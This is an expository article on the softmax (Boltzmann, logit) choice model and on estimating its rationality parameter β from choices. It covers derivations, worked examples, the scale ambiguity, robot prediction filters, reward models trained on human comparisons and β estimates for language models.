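# Estimating how rational a person is from their choices, and rationality that varies with state

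## The softmax choice rule and its rationality parameter

The softmax choice rule is a mathematical model of a person who tends to choose the better option but does not always do so. It developed in psychology and economics, where it is usually called the logit model. Researchers in artificial intelligence often call it Boltzmann rationality, and they use it both to predict what people will do from what they want and to infer what people want from what they do. A single number, the rationality parameter β, sets how consistently the person picks the best option.

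The model starts from a choice set, meaning the options among which the person chooses, and a reward for each option, meaning a number that measures how good the option is for that person (economists say "utility"). The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / Σ exp(β · r(b)),

where r(a) is the reward of a and the sum runs over every option b in the choice set. Each option has a positive weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and its probability is its share of the total weight.

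Suppose a person chooses between two options with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 0, both weights equal 1, so the person picks the better option with probability 0.50. At β = 1, the weights are about 2.72 and 1, and the probability rises to 0.73. At β = 5, the weights are about 148 and 1, and the probability is 0.993.

Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves a very simple relation:

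log [P(a) / P(b)] = β · (r(a) − r(b)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing a over b. Under softmax, it equals the reward difference multiplied by β, so a person chooses the worse option less often as the difference grows. With β = 1, they choose it 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 unit, 4.7% when they differ by 3, and 0.7% when they differ by 5. β always multiplies a reward difference, so its size has no meaning until someone fixes the unit of reward (the scale ambiguity).

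### Three routes to the formula

Many other functions would give better options higher probabilities. Three well-known arguments support the exponential one, and β means something different in each.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from an axiom about choice probabilities. As McFadden (1976) describes it in his survey *Quantal Choice Analysis*, the axiom requires the relative odds of two options to stay the same when further options become available. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and its probability is its share of the total weight. Deriving an exponential weight requires one more assumption, that the odds of a over b depend only on the difference between their rewards. Pitis (2026) builds this assumption into his version of the axiom in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Write ψ(d) for the odds at difference d. The odds of a over b, times the odds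 of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better options are also more probable, only ψ(d) = exp(βd) with a positive β satisfies this equation. In this derivation, β is an undetermined constant that gives the rate at which log-odds rise with reward, and it has no psychological content. The proof also needs at least three options. With two, any rising function of the reward difference satisfies the axiom, which is a drawback because much preference data consists of choices between pairs.

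Economists have objected to Luce's axiom since at least 1960, when Gérard Debreu pointed out that it implies implausible probabilities when some options are similar. McFadden's example is a choice between a pony and a bicycle. If the two are equally attractive, softmax gives each a probability of one half. Adding a second bicycle that differs from the first only in colour changes the probabilities to one third each. Intuitively, the pony should keep its one half and the two bicycles should share the rest.

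Bobu, Scobee and colleagues tested this on people in *LESS is More* (2020), using an online study with simple grid maps. One group saw two equally short paths round an obstacle, mirror images of each other, and 47.5% took the left one. A second group saw the same map with two more paths added on the right, much like the one already there. Given the first group's preferences, softmax predicts that only 23% of the second group will go left, but 41% did. The second group had 37 people, which was enough to reject the softmax prediction but not to establish the researchers' rival model, in which similar paths share their weight and the left path keeps its 47.5%.

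A second derivation puts the randomness in the person's evaluation of the options. In the random utility model, which McFadden traces to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, each option has an average value plus a random component, and the person chooses the option with the highest total at that moment. Thurstone used normally distributed noise, which gives a slightly different formula (probit). Softmax results when the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with Prob(ε < y) = exp(−e^(−y)), which McFadden calls Weibull in his survey. His own version of the model dates from *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). If the person maximises r(a) + ε(a)/β, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax and β is the inverse of the noise scale, so the noise on each option has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β units of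 reward.

One reason to assume Gumbel noise is that no other distribution fits Luce's axiom. John Yellott proved this for choices among three options in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977), and found that other distributions also work for choices between two. This reason is mathematical, but Matějka and McKay note in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that there is no clear economic or psychological reason.

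Under this derivation, a low β need not mean that anybody made a mistake. McFadden observes that one person who draws new values at every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes, each of whom chooses once, perfectly. The random part may also stand for things the person knows and the observer does not.

On the third route the person is economising. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, model a decision-maker who begins with some default behaviour p₀ and pays for moving away from it. The decision-maker picks the probabilities p that maximise

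Σ p(a) · r(a) − (1/β) · Σ p(a) · log [p(a) / p₀(a)].

The first term is expected reward. The second is an information cost, which grows as p departs from the default. The solution is p(a) ∝ p₀(a) · exp(β · r(a)), and if the default treats all options alike this is the softmax rule. (With such a default, charging for information is the same, up to a constant, as paying a bonus of 1/β per unit of entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread.)

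In the earlier example with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 1, a coin toss earns 0.5 on average and has no information penalty. Choosing the better option with certainty earns 1 but has a penalty of 0.69, for a net reward of 0.31, which is worse than the coin toss. Choosing it with probability 0.73 earns 0.73 on average and has a penalty of 0.11, for a net reward of 0.62, the highest possible at this β.

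Here 1/β is the utility deducted for each unit of information the person processes. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) similarly describes β as the exchange rate between bits and units of utility. As β grows without limit, the person becomes perfectly rational, and at β = 0 the person falls back on the default. Ortega and Braun also allow negative values, which describe an "anti-rational" chooser who favours the worst option. If β reflects the effort of thinking, we would expect it to vary with how hard or hurried a situation is. This is the idea behind state-dependent rationality, β(s).

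Matějka and McKay reach a similar formula for a person who does not know the rewards beforehand but can learn about them by giving up some utility. The utility given up per unit of information, λ, plays the role of 1/β. The choice probabilities are softmax with extra weight on options that looked promising in advance, and they reduce to plain softmax when the options look alike beforehand. Such a person ignores an option already known to be a duplicate, so the bicycles cause no problem. The exponential form depends on measuring information by Shannon entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures can yield other random utility models.

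### Sequences of actions

Many tasks consist of a series of choices, each of which affects what is possible later. The usual description has states (the situations a person can be in), actions, probabilities for which state follows each action, and a reward for each step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and then continuing in some specified way, with later rewards usually discounted. To extend softmax to sequences, one replaces the rewards with Q-values. There are two conventions for specifying the continuation, both standard according to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

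In the version that Skalse and Abate call Boltzmann-rational, the Q-values assume optimal behaviour from the next step onward. The person is noisy now but plans as if all of his or her later choices will be perfect. The alternative is an agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus over the whole sequence. Its "soft" Q-values take its own later randomness into account, by giving each future state the value (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q), where the sum runs over the actions available there. (Skalse and Abate write α for 1/β in this second model.)

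To motivate the second model as a picture of human behaviour, they imagine two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster but with connections to miss. A traveller of limited rationality may be more likely to take the direct train, even if an optimal traveller would take the other. With β = 1 and some invented values, the same routes also show how the two models differ. Suppose the direct train is worth 0, whether the traveller then sits in the front or rear carriage. The other route is worth 0.5 if she goes to the right platform at the change and −5 if she goes to the wrong one. The first kind of agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the connection with probability 0.62. For the second kind, the direct train has a soft value of log 2, or 0.69, because two equally good actions follow it, and the connection has a soft value of 0.50. This agent therefore takes the connection with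 probability only 0.45. It is more likely to choose the worse route, which cannot happen with the first agent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction, noting that the entropy-maximising agent may take suboptimal actions with high probability.

The soft value is never lower than the value of the best available action, so it isn't quite a deduction for expected mistakes. It adds a bonus when several actions are about equally good, which Pitis interprets as the worth of being able to choose. In the example, the direct train is preferred because it has two carriages. If we count the carriages as one action, the train's soft value falls to 0 and the preference disappears, as in the bicycle problem.

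Roboticists often apply the rule to whole trajectories, so that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Bobu and colleagues describe this version, with β absorbed into the reward. It gives the same probabilities as the entropy-maximising agent when each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting. The four journeys above have weights of 1, 1, 1.65 and 0.007, and the last two, which involve the connection, make up 45% of the total.

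Pitis proves that in any finite problem with ordinary discounting, a higher β never lowers the reward the soft agent actually earns, which supports calling β a "rationality parameter."

### Lapses, biases and sampling temperature

A person can also choose badly in ways that β does not describe. Someone who is distracted, or who presses the wrong key, may choose at random on a fixed share of occasions, called the lapse rate, whatever is at stake. Under the corresponding rule for artificial agents, ε-greedy, the agent chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best option. With two options, it picks the worse one with probability ε/2, whether that option is worse by 1 unit or 100. Pitis points out that ε-greedy also breaks Luce's axiom. At ε = 0.1, the odds of the best option over another are 19 to 1 when there are two options, and 28 to 1 when there is also a third, inferior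 one.

The distinction between lapses and softmax errors matters when fitting β to data. Under softmax with β = 1, the probability of choosing an option worth 10 units less than the only alternative is about 0.00005. For a person who chooses at random 2% of the time and otherwise always takes the better of the two options, it is 0.01. If the fitted model doesn't allow for lapses, a few careless clicks on easy questions can greatly lower the estimate of β, even if the person is very consistent everywhere else.

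A systematic bias pushes choices in one direction instead of scattering them. Skalse and Abate mention two that behavioural scientists have documented extensively: hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount a reward steeply for a short delay and much less for each further delay, and sensitivity to risk. Raising β corrects neither bias, because it makes the person follow the biased valuation more closely. Under softmax with any positive β, the better of two options is always the more likely choice, so an observer who relies on softmax and sees someone reliably take the worse option will conclude that it was the better one.

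The sampling temperature τ of a language model has the same mathematical role as 1/β, but a low temperature does not guarantee good choices. The model computes a score (a logit) for every possible next token, divides the scores by τ and applies softmax. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this is exactly a random utility model with Gumbel noise of scale τ. Whoever runs the model can set τ directly, whereas an observer has to infer a person's β. The scores also need not track reward, so a temperature near zero, which makes the model produce its highest-scoring token every time, can still lead to poor choices. In Buchanan and Foster's tests of twelve models on investment choices, moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and lowering the temperature does not correct that.

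The word "temperature" also causes some confusion. In physics it is the inverse of β, so a high temperature means more randomness. But Skalse and Abate call β itself a temperature, and some other authors write the rule in terms of 1/β.

### Inferring rewards from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. The behaviour typically comes as demonstrations, which are sequences of actions showing how a task should be done. Inferring the reward requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, and softmax is among the most common. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using the inferred reward to make a machine imitate a skill and using it to learn what the person values. A wrong reward is acceptable for the first purpose if the imitation is good,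 but not for the second.

Comparisons, in which a person sees two options or trajectories and picks the better one, are the other main source of data. With two options, softmax gives the probability of picking a as 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(a) − r(b)))). Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and it is the usual starting point for learning a reward from human judgements of a language model's answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons to prefer interactive feedback of this kind to demonstrations. People find it much easier to give, they can judge a performance that they could not produce themselves, and they often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do. Demonstrations remain useful alongside comparisons, for instance as initial training that feedback then refines.

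With either kind of data, the inference can be a routine use of Bayes' rule, as it is in Bobu and colleagues' work. The observer starts with a probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability that softmax gives to the observed choice under that reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose an observer thinks a person is equally likely to prefer tea to coffee by 1 unit or coffee to tea by 1 unit, and then sees the person take tea. The probability that the person prefers tea rises from 0.50 to 0.73 if β is 1 and to 0.993 if β is 5, but stays at 0.50 if β is 0. How much a single choice reveals therefore depends on β, so the observer needs a value for β before treating the choice as evidence.

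## Estimating the rationality parameter when the rewards are known

The simplest way to estimate β is to watch a person choose among options whose rewards the observer already knows. Each candidate β then implies a probability for the choices the person made, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the β that makes those choices most probable.

For a single choice, the logarithm of the softmax probability is

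ℓ(β) = β · r(a) − log Σ exp(β · r(b)),

where a is the option the person took and the sum runs over the choice set. For a series of separate choices, the observer adds these terms together. Differentiating the first term with respect to β gives r(a). Differentiating the second gives the average reward that a softmax chooser with this β would earn. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

Σ [reward obtained − reward expected under the model at β],

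with one term per choice. If the person earned more than the model expects, a higher β fits better, and at the best β the two totals match. It follows that only the total reward matters. Two people who face the same questions and earn the same total get the same estimate, even if one made a single expensive mistake and the other made several cheap ones.

A suboptimal choice can raise the estimate. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0. Someone who picks the second does better than the random average of 0.63, and this choice on its own is most probable at β = ln 9, or about 2.20.

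The slope of the log-likelihood falls as β rises, because a more consistent chooser earns more on average, so the log-likelihood has at most one peak. For each choice, the slope falls at a rate equal to the variance of reward under the model. The sum of these variances over all the choices is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the choices determine β. The standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the Fisher information.

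With a pair of options whose rewards differ by d, the variance is d² · p · (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better one. Suppose a person answers ten such questions with d = 1 and gets eight right. The slope of the log-likelihood is zero when p = 0.8, so β = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. The information is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, and the standard error is about 0.79. This estimate is poor because nine correct answers would have given 2.20 and seven would have given 0.85, and its 95% interval just includes zero, the value for random choice. If the person gets 80 right out of 100, the estimate is the same but the standard error falls to 0.25.

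### Perfect scores

Now suppose the person gets all ten right. At any finite β the model predicts some errors, so the person has earned more than predicted and the slope is positive. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as β grows, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Statisticians call this problem separation when it occurs in logistic regression.

Perfect scores on short tests are common. A person with β = 1.39 gets ten out of ten on these questions 11% of the time, and a person with β = 3 does so 62% of the time. A perfect score sets no upper limit on β, but it does rule out low values, since anyone with β below 1.05 would get one less than 5% of the time.

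The usual fix is a prior, a probability distribution over β that the observer sets before seeing the choices. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, writes the rationality parameter as α and gives it a lognormal prior with a median of 1 and 90% of its probability between 0.19 and 5.18. Combining this prior with the ten correct answers gives a median of about 3.4 and a 90% interval from about 1.2 to 10.

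These numbers are finite, but the upper end of the interval depends almost entirely on the prior. When Helzner later tested language models on insurance claims, he switched to a prior with a median of about 20, because under the first prior his simulated agents chose nearly at random in that task. With the second prior, our ten answers would give an estimate of about 20. An observer who sees a perfect score should report how the estimate changes with the prior, or ask harder questions.

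### Which questions reveal the most about β

If two options are equally good, everyone chooses between them at random, whatever their β, so the choice reveals nothing about β. If one option is vastly better, everyone with a moderate β chooses it, so the choice reveals little. The most informative questions lie in between. For a fixed β, the information d² · p · (1 − p) is greatest when x = β · d satisfies x · tanh(x/2) = 2, which gives x = 2.40. The person then chooses the better option 92% of the time.

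The table shows how many questions it takes to bring the standard error down to 20% of β, if every question has the same reward difference.

| β × reward difference | Share of correct choices | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 430 |
| 1 | 73% | 130 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 57 |
| 4 | 98% | 88 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 280 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,500 |

So even with ideal questions, a decent estimate takes dozens of choices. The ideal difference also depends on β, which the observer doesn't know yet: it is 4.8 for a person with β = 0.5 and 0.48 for a person with β = 5. A sensible test starts with a wide range of differences and then concentrates on those at which the person makes occasional mistakes. A few very easy questions are also useful. They reveal little about β, but a person who follows softmax almost never gets them wrong, so errors on them suggest lapses.

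### Calibration rewards

Outside a laboratory, an observer rarely knows what an option is worth to someone. One solution is the calibration phase described in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022). The researchers give the person a known reward function, the calibration reward, and ask for feedback that pursues it. They then pick the β that maximises the likelihood of that feedback.

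The test environment is a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, in which each of four colours has its own reward. A person can give feedback by demonstrating a route, by comparing two routes, or by watching a robot's planned route and deciding where to stop it. The choice set is the actions available at each step for a demonstration, the two routes for a comparison, and the possible stopping times for a stop. Demonstrations take more computation because the soft Q-values change with β, so the computer must recompute them for each value it tries.

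Ghosal and colleagues used four randomly chosen calibration rewards, with five queries for each. In simulations, the average error in β was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three types of feedback. The simulated people followed the softmax rule exactly, so this tests the fitting procedure and not the model of human behaviour. Estimates cannot be this accurate for very consistent people, who have a high β, if they answer only twenty comparisons, because the standard error is at least a third of β even with ideal questions.

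The researchers also ran a small study with seven people, each of whom gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. To estimate β for one reward function, they used the person's feedback on the other four. They had deliberately made demonstrations difficult by adding slippery controls, whereas people answered the comparisons almost perfectly. A β from one type of feedback therefore may not suit another, even for the same person. (Using the calibrated β also led to better inferences about rewards from the demonstrations.)

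The method's main weakness is that the person has to adopt a reward that isn't their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume they can "incept" the calibration reward into someone's head. If a participant forgets which colour is worth more, or avoids red tiles out of habit, the resulting choices are counted as noise and lower the estimate of β, even though the participant might pursue their own goals very consistently. If someone cares about the assigned points only half as much as the researchers assume, the estimate of β is half what it should be. Paying people according to the assigned reward can reduce this problem, but it doesn't help with misunderstanding or forgetting.

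Calibration may also make a person look more rational than they are in the decisions the observer cares about, because following a rule about colours may be much easier than weighing up a job offer.

Even if the person adopts the reward completely, the estimate has to hold for other rewards too. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on simulated people with systematic biases. The best-fitting β was nearly the same for every reward function when the simulated person cared too little about the future, but it varied much more when the person was too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. A single β from calibration describes an overly optimistic or pessimistic person poorly, because the size of their errors depends on what they are trying to achieve.

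### When people learn the values by trial

In many psychology experiments the observer knows what each option pays but the participant has to find out. The standard model gives the participant an estimated value V for each option. After each payoff, the participant moves the estimate towards it by a fraction η, the learning rate:

V ← V + η · (payoff − V).

The participant then chooses by softmax over these estimated values. The observer has to infer both η and β, which are easy to confuse because fast learning with noisy choice can look like slow learning with consistent choice.

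Suppose one option always pays 1, the other always pays 0, and the participant sees both payoffs after every round. Both estimates start at zero. After k rounds, the log-odds of choosing the better option are

β · (1 − (1 − η)^k).

After one round, the log-odds of choosing the better option are β · η. A participant with η = 0.1 and β = 5 and another with η = 0.5 and β = 1 both have log-odds of 0.5, so both choose the better option 62% of the time. Telling them apart requires more rounds. After twenty rounds, the slow but consistent learner chooses the better option 99% of the time and the fast but noisy one 73%.

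Suppose the true learning rate η is 0.1 and the true β is 5. The Fisher information then implies that estimates of the two parameters from the first ten choices have a correlation of about −0.99. The standard error of β is about eight times larger than it would be if the observer knew η. Later choices help, because the participant's estimated values settle and the log-odds approach β. But by then the choices are so easy that the participant rarely makes a mistake, so each one reveals little. If the payoffs keep changing, the values never settle, and the observer may learn little more than the product of β and η.

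Parameter recovery is a standard check for this kind of problem. The researcher picks true parameter values, simulates choices from them, fits the model to those choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. Helzner did this for a model that has a similar trade-off but no learning. The observer in that model has to estimate the person's beliefs and utilities as well as β. Helzner fixed the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, which gives β a definite unit.

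In 50 simulated cases, the estimates of β were accurate. The 90% intervals contained the true value 45 times and the average error was small, though the prior pulled estimates of large β values downwards and their intervals were wider. The estimates of beliefs and utilities were poor, because a change in one could compensate for a change in the other. The estimates of β were still accurate in this design, but Helzner stresses that the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. The learning-rate example shows why we can't expect such a guarantee, since β is itself one of the two parameters that compensate for each other there.

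He also tested whether more choices or a different kind of choice would improve the estimate of β. Doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 reduced the typical error in β by 27%, close to the 29% expected from the square-root rule. Replacing half of the 50 choices with gambles whose probabilities the person knows did not detectably improve the estimate. Although in theory those gambles allow an observer with enough data to determine the utilities exactly, 25 of them narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%.

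Helzner also showed that checking parameters one at a time can miss trade-offs between them. He ran 999 simulations to test whether each parameter's intervals contained the true value as often as they should. Every parameter passed, including the beliefs and utilities that the data could barely tell apart, because a wide interval can still contain the true value at the right rate. To find a trade-off, the researcher has to look at the parameters together, for instance by plotting the estimates of β against those of the learning rate.

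### Updating β while a person moves

A robot that shares a room with people needs a usable estimate of a person's β after a few actions, and has to revise it if the person's behaviour changes. Roboticists do this with a Bayes filter, which assigns a probability to each of a few candidate values of β and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action.

Suppose β is 0.1, 1 or 10, with each value equally likely at first, and a person repeatedly chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 1. After three correct choices, the probabilities of the three values are 9%, 25% and 65%. If the fourth choice is wrong, they become 40%, 60% and 0.03%. A single mistake almost rules out β = 10 because mistakes are nearly impossible at that value. The person would then have to make 25 correct choices in a row for β = 10 to become as likely as β = 1 again.

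For this reason, the filters usually include a step that lets old evidence fade. Between observations, the robot mixes a little of the starting distribution back in:

new belief = (1 − ε) · old belief + ε · starting belief.

With ε = 0.05, the probability of β = 10 after the mistake goes back up to 1.7% and recovers much faster from there. The robot gives up some precision when β is constant to notice when β changes.

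Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used such a filter to help a small drone avoid a walking person. The drone assumed that the person wanted to reach a known place by the shortest route and tracked about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The prediction stayed close to the direct path when β was high but spread over much of the room when β was low, so the drone then kept further away.

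The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three situations, then replayed them alongside a simulated drone. They compared a drone that used the filter with two that kept β fixed, one at 0.05 and the other at 10. When people walked straight to a goal in the drone's model, all three drones performed similarly. In the second situation, people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the model. The drone with the filter almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. In the third, people visited two goals that were in the model and then walked to one that wasn't. The filter made little difference to safety but saved several seconds. Because the walks were recordings, the people couldn't react to the drone.

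Someone who steps around the coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but the drone's estimate of β falls because the reward in its model doesn't include the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore call β "model confidence" instead of rationality. In a calibration test, the researcher has at least told the person what the reward is. The reward in the drone's model is only a guess, and any error in it lowers β just as human inconsistency would. The cause of a low β hardly matters for avoiding collisions, since the drone should be careful in either case, but it matters a great deal if someone uses the estimate to judge the person.

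*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) takes this reading further by removing the reward. Its system uses a neural network to predict how a driver will steer and accelerate, then divides the variance of the prediction by β. The prediction is unchanged at β = 1 and widens at lower values, so β measures how far to trust the network rather than how well the driver pursues a goal. The filter tracks only a low and a high value of β and uses their weighted average. In one simulated example, another driver made an unexpected U-turn, and the system detected the possible collision two seconds earlier than it would have without the filter.

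*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of guessing the wrong goal by keeping a probability for every combination of β and destination. A shopper who turns away from the dairy shelf may be wandering, or may be walking purposefully to the bakery. A filter that considered only the dairy shelf would have to lower its estimate of β, but the joint filter can keep the estimate high and shift probability to the bakery, provided that the bakery is on its list of destinations.

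Tracking all these combinations takes a lot of computation, especially if the robot has to predict several seconds ahead. Lu and colleagues simulate 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. With five values of β and ten destinations, they can update the prediction for one person about 125 times a second, roughly 300 times faster than a basic version on an ordinary processor. In a real room with five people and 21 possible destinations, the system ran at 11 updates a second while a wheeled robot drove among the people at an average of 0.7 metres per second.

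These tests show that the method runs fast enough on a real robot. They don't measure how much estimating β contributes to safety, because they didn't compare it with using a fixed value. The researchers attribute some near-misses to errors in tracking people and in the model. At first the robot was too cautious around groups because the predictions filled most of the free space, so the team had to rule out fast movements for anyone standing still. People also changed course in response to the robot, which the model doesn't allow for. The filter may therefore give a lower estimate of rationality for someone who steps aside for the robot than for someone who walks straight on.

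### Estimates for language models

Researchers have also begun to estimate β for language models. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, gave GPT-4o-mini a classic probability puzzle. Someone draws a ball from one of two boxes, which contain different proportions of red and blue balls, and the model must choose which box it came from. A correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, so Bayes' rule gives the expected reward of each answer. The researchers asked 400 versions of the puzzle 20 times each, at three sampling temperatures, and fitted a logistic curve to the share of answers that named the left box.

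The fitted parameter, written λ in the paper, was effectively infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at temperature 0.5 and 8.93 at temperature 1. The infinite value is another case of the separation problem. At temperature 0 the model gives essentially the same answer every time, so asking 20 times adds little information over asking once. Repetition alone doesn't make the estimate infinite, because a model that repeated a wrong answer on some of the puzzles would get a finite one. The infinite estimate means that the model's answers almost always favoured the more probable box, and it sets no upper limit on β.

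The two finite numbers are harder to interpret. With these rewards, λ in the paper's formula equals β, but the slope of the curve against the probability of the left box is 4λ. The paper describes its regression coefficient as λ. If the reported numbers are really slopes, β is 3.3 at temperature 0.5 and 2.2 at temperature 1. When one box has a 70% probability of being correct, a model with β = 8.93 chooses it 99.9% of the time, while a model with β = 2.2 chooses it 86% of the time.

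If the model's internal scores were exactly proportional to expected reward, halving the temperature would double β, but the estimate rose by only 48%. A likely explanation is that the scores also contain errors that differ from puzzle to puzzle, which a lower temperature doesn't remove. The estimates are also less precise than they seem. To make the curve symmetric, Huang and colleagues added a mirror image of each data point, turning 400 points into 800. The copies contain no new information, so a regression that counts them as separate observations gives standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.4.

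Helzner had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which insurance claims to investigate and, in a second task, choose between gambles on urns. He ran each model on each task at five sampling temperatures, with about 300 choices at each temperature. He presented every problem in three different orders because early trials showed that an option's position affected the answers. Temperature had a clear effect on β in two of the four combinations of model and task. The results for the other two were inconclusive. Helzner attributes this to limited precision and does not take it as evidence that temperature has no effect.

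His estimates of β reflect more than the final choice, because a language model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble and then chose based on these assessments. A low β could therefore come from poor assessments as well as from inconsistent choosing. The rewards were also not fully known, unlike in the puzzle with the boxes, so he had to estimate the models' beliefs and utilities along with β. All three language models in these two studies date from 2024, so the estimates are weak evidence about current systems.

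Helzner also warns against reading β as a general rationality score. He can compare values of β within one task because the best outcome always has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. But the insurance task and the urn task have different outcomes, so a utility of 1 doesn't mean the same thing in both, and neither does a given value of β.

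## Why choices alone do not separate rationality from the size of rewards

When an observer knows the rewards, a person's choices determine β. When the observer knows neither, the choices determine only β multiplied by the rewards. To see this, multiply every reward by a positive number c and divide β by c. The weight of each option becomes

exp((β/c) · c · r(a)) = exp(β · r(a)),

which is the weight it had before, so every choice probability stays the same.

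Someone who chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time has log-odds of about 2 in favour of tea. That fits a reward difference of 1 with rationality β = 2, a difference of 2 with β = 1, or a difference of 200 with β = 0.01. Because of this scale ambiguity, we can't tell from the choices whether the person has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or has a mild preference and chooses carefully, even if we watch them for longer.

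### When the unit of reward matters

An observer can rank a person's options without knowing the unit of reward, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. It also preserves the ranking of gambles by expected reward and the ratios of differences between rewards. For example, if the difference in reward between tea and coffee is twice the difference between coffee and water, it is still twice as large at any scale. An assistant that only has to pick the best option for one person therefore doesn't need to know the scale.

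The ambiguity between rationality and reward size matters when comparing people. Suppose Ann chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time, Ben does so 73% of the time, and only one of them can have the last cup of tea. If they have the same rationality β, Ann's preference is twice as strong as Ben's. If Ben's β is a quarter of Ann's, his preference is twice as strong as hers. Both cases produce the same choice rates, so the choices alone can't show who prefers tea more strongly.

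The unit also matters when the assistant weighs a reward against a penalty that somebody else has fixed. Say that fetching Ann's tea carries a penalty of 1.5 units. If her β is 1, the tea is worth 2 units more to her than the coffee, and the trip is worthwhile. If her β is 2, the tea is worth only 1 unit more, and the trip is not. The problem disappears if Ann's own choices show how much she minds the trip, because the tea and the trip are then measured in the same unknown unit. Economists rely on this to measure willingness to pay. For example, they divide the weight a person puts on travel time by the weight they put on money, and β cancels.

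A robot that learns from both demonstrations and comparisons has a similar problem, since it must decide how much weight to give each. In the study by Ghosal and colleagues with slippery controls, a robot that assumed the same β for both would have given a skid during a demonstration as much weight as a considered answer to a comparison. To weight the two kinds of feedback properly, a robot needs only the ratio of their β values.

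### Fixing β at 1

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers, and developers usually train it on data in which people compare two answers. The standard training formula leaves out β, which is the same as setting β = 1.

The reward model fits the comparisons equally well without a separate β, because the network can produce scores of any size and so learns β · r instead of r. One unit of learned reward is then the difference at which people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If hasty labellers with half the β replace careful ones, every difference between learned scores halves, even though the answers are as good as before.

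The ranking of the answers stays the same. But developers usually then train the language model to maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, and that penalty does not shrink when the learned reward does. With the hasty labellers, the penalty counts for twice as much relative to the reward, so the language model changes less. Developers can compensate by lowering the penalty, but no single adjustment works if β varies between questions, for instance because labellers judge arithmetic more consistently than tone. The reward model then understates how much tone matters compared with arithmetic.

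Pooling choices from people with different preferences can also make a reward model favour the answer with the lower average reward. Suppose six out of ten labellers prefer answer a by 2 units and the other four prefer answer b by 6 units, all with β = 1. On average, b is better by 1.2 units. But the labellers choose a 53% of the time, so a reward model trained on their pooled choices gives a the higher score. According to work cited in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), unlimited data would not correct this. The fitted rewards follow the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they beat the others, and this ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward.

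### What two groups reveal together

Choices determine the ratio of β between two groups with the same rewards, even though they don't determine β for either group. Suppose rested people choose the better of two options 88% of the time and tired people choose it 73% of the time. Their log-odds of choosing it are about 2 and 1. Each log-odds equals β times the difference in reward between the options, so dividing one by the other cancels that difference and shows that the rested group's β is about twice the tired group's. The values of β could be 2 and 1 if the options differ by 1 unit of reward, or 0.2 and 0.1 if they differ by 10.

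Testing more pairs of options partly checks the assumption that both groups have the same rewards. The ratio should be 2 on every pair, so if both groups choose the better option 73% of the time on another pair, they must differ in something besides β. But this check can't detect a difference in the overall strength of preferences. If tired people were just as consistent but cared half as much about everything, the data would look the same.

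Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, brought this point to marketing research, where analysts use the logit model to estimate how much customers care about things such as price and quality. Analysts often compared these estimates between data sets, such as a survey and a record of purchases. Swait and Louviere pointed out that the estimates differ in size whenever one data set is noisier, even if the customers' tastes are identical.

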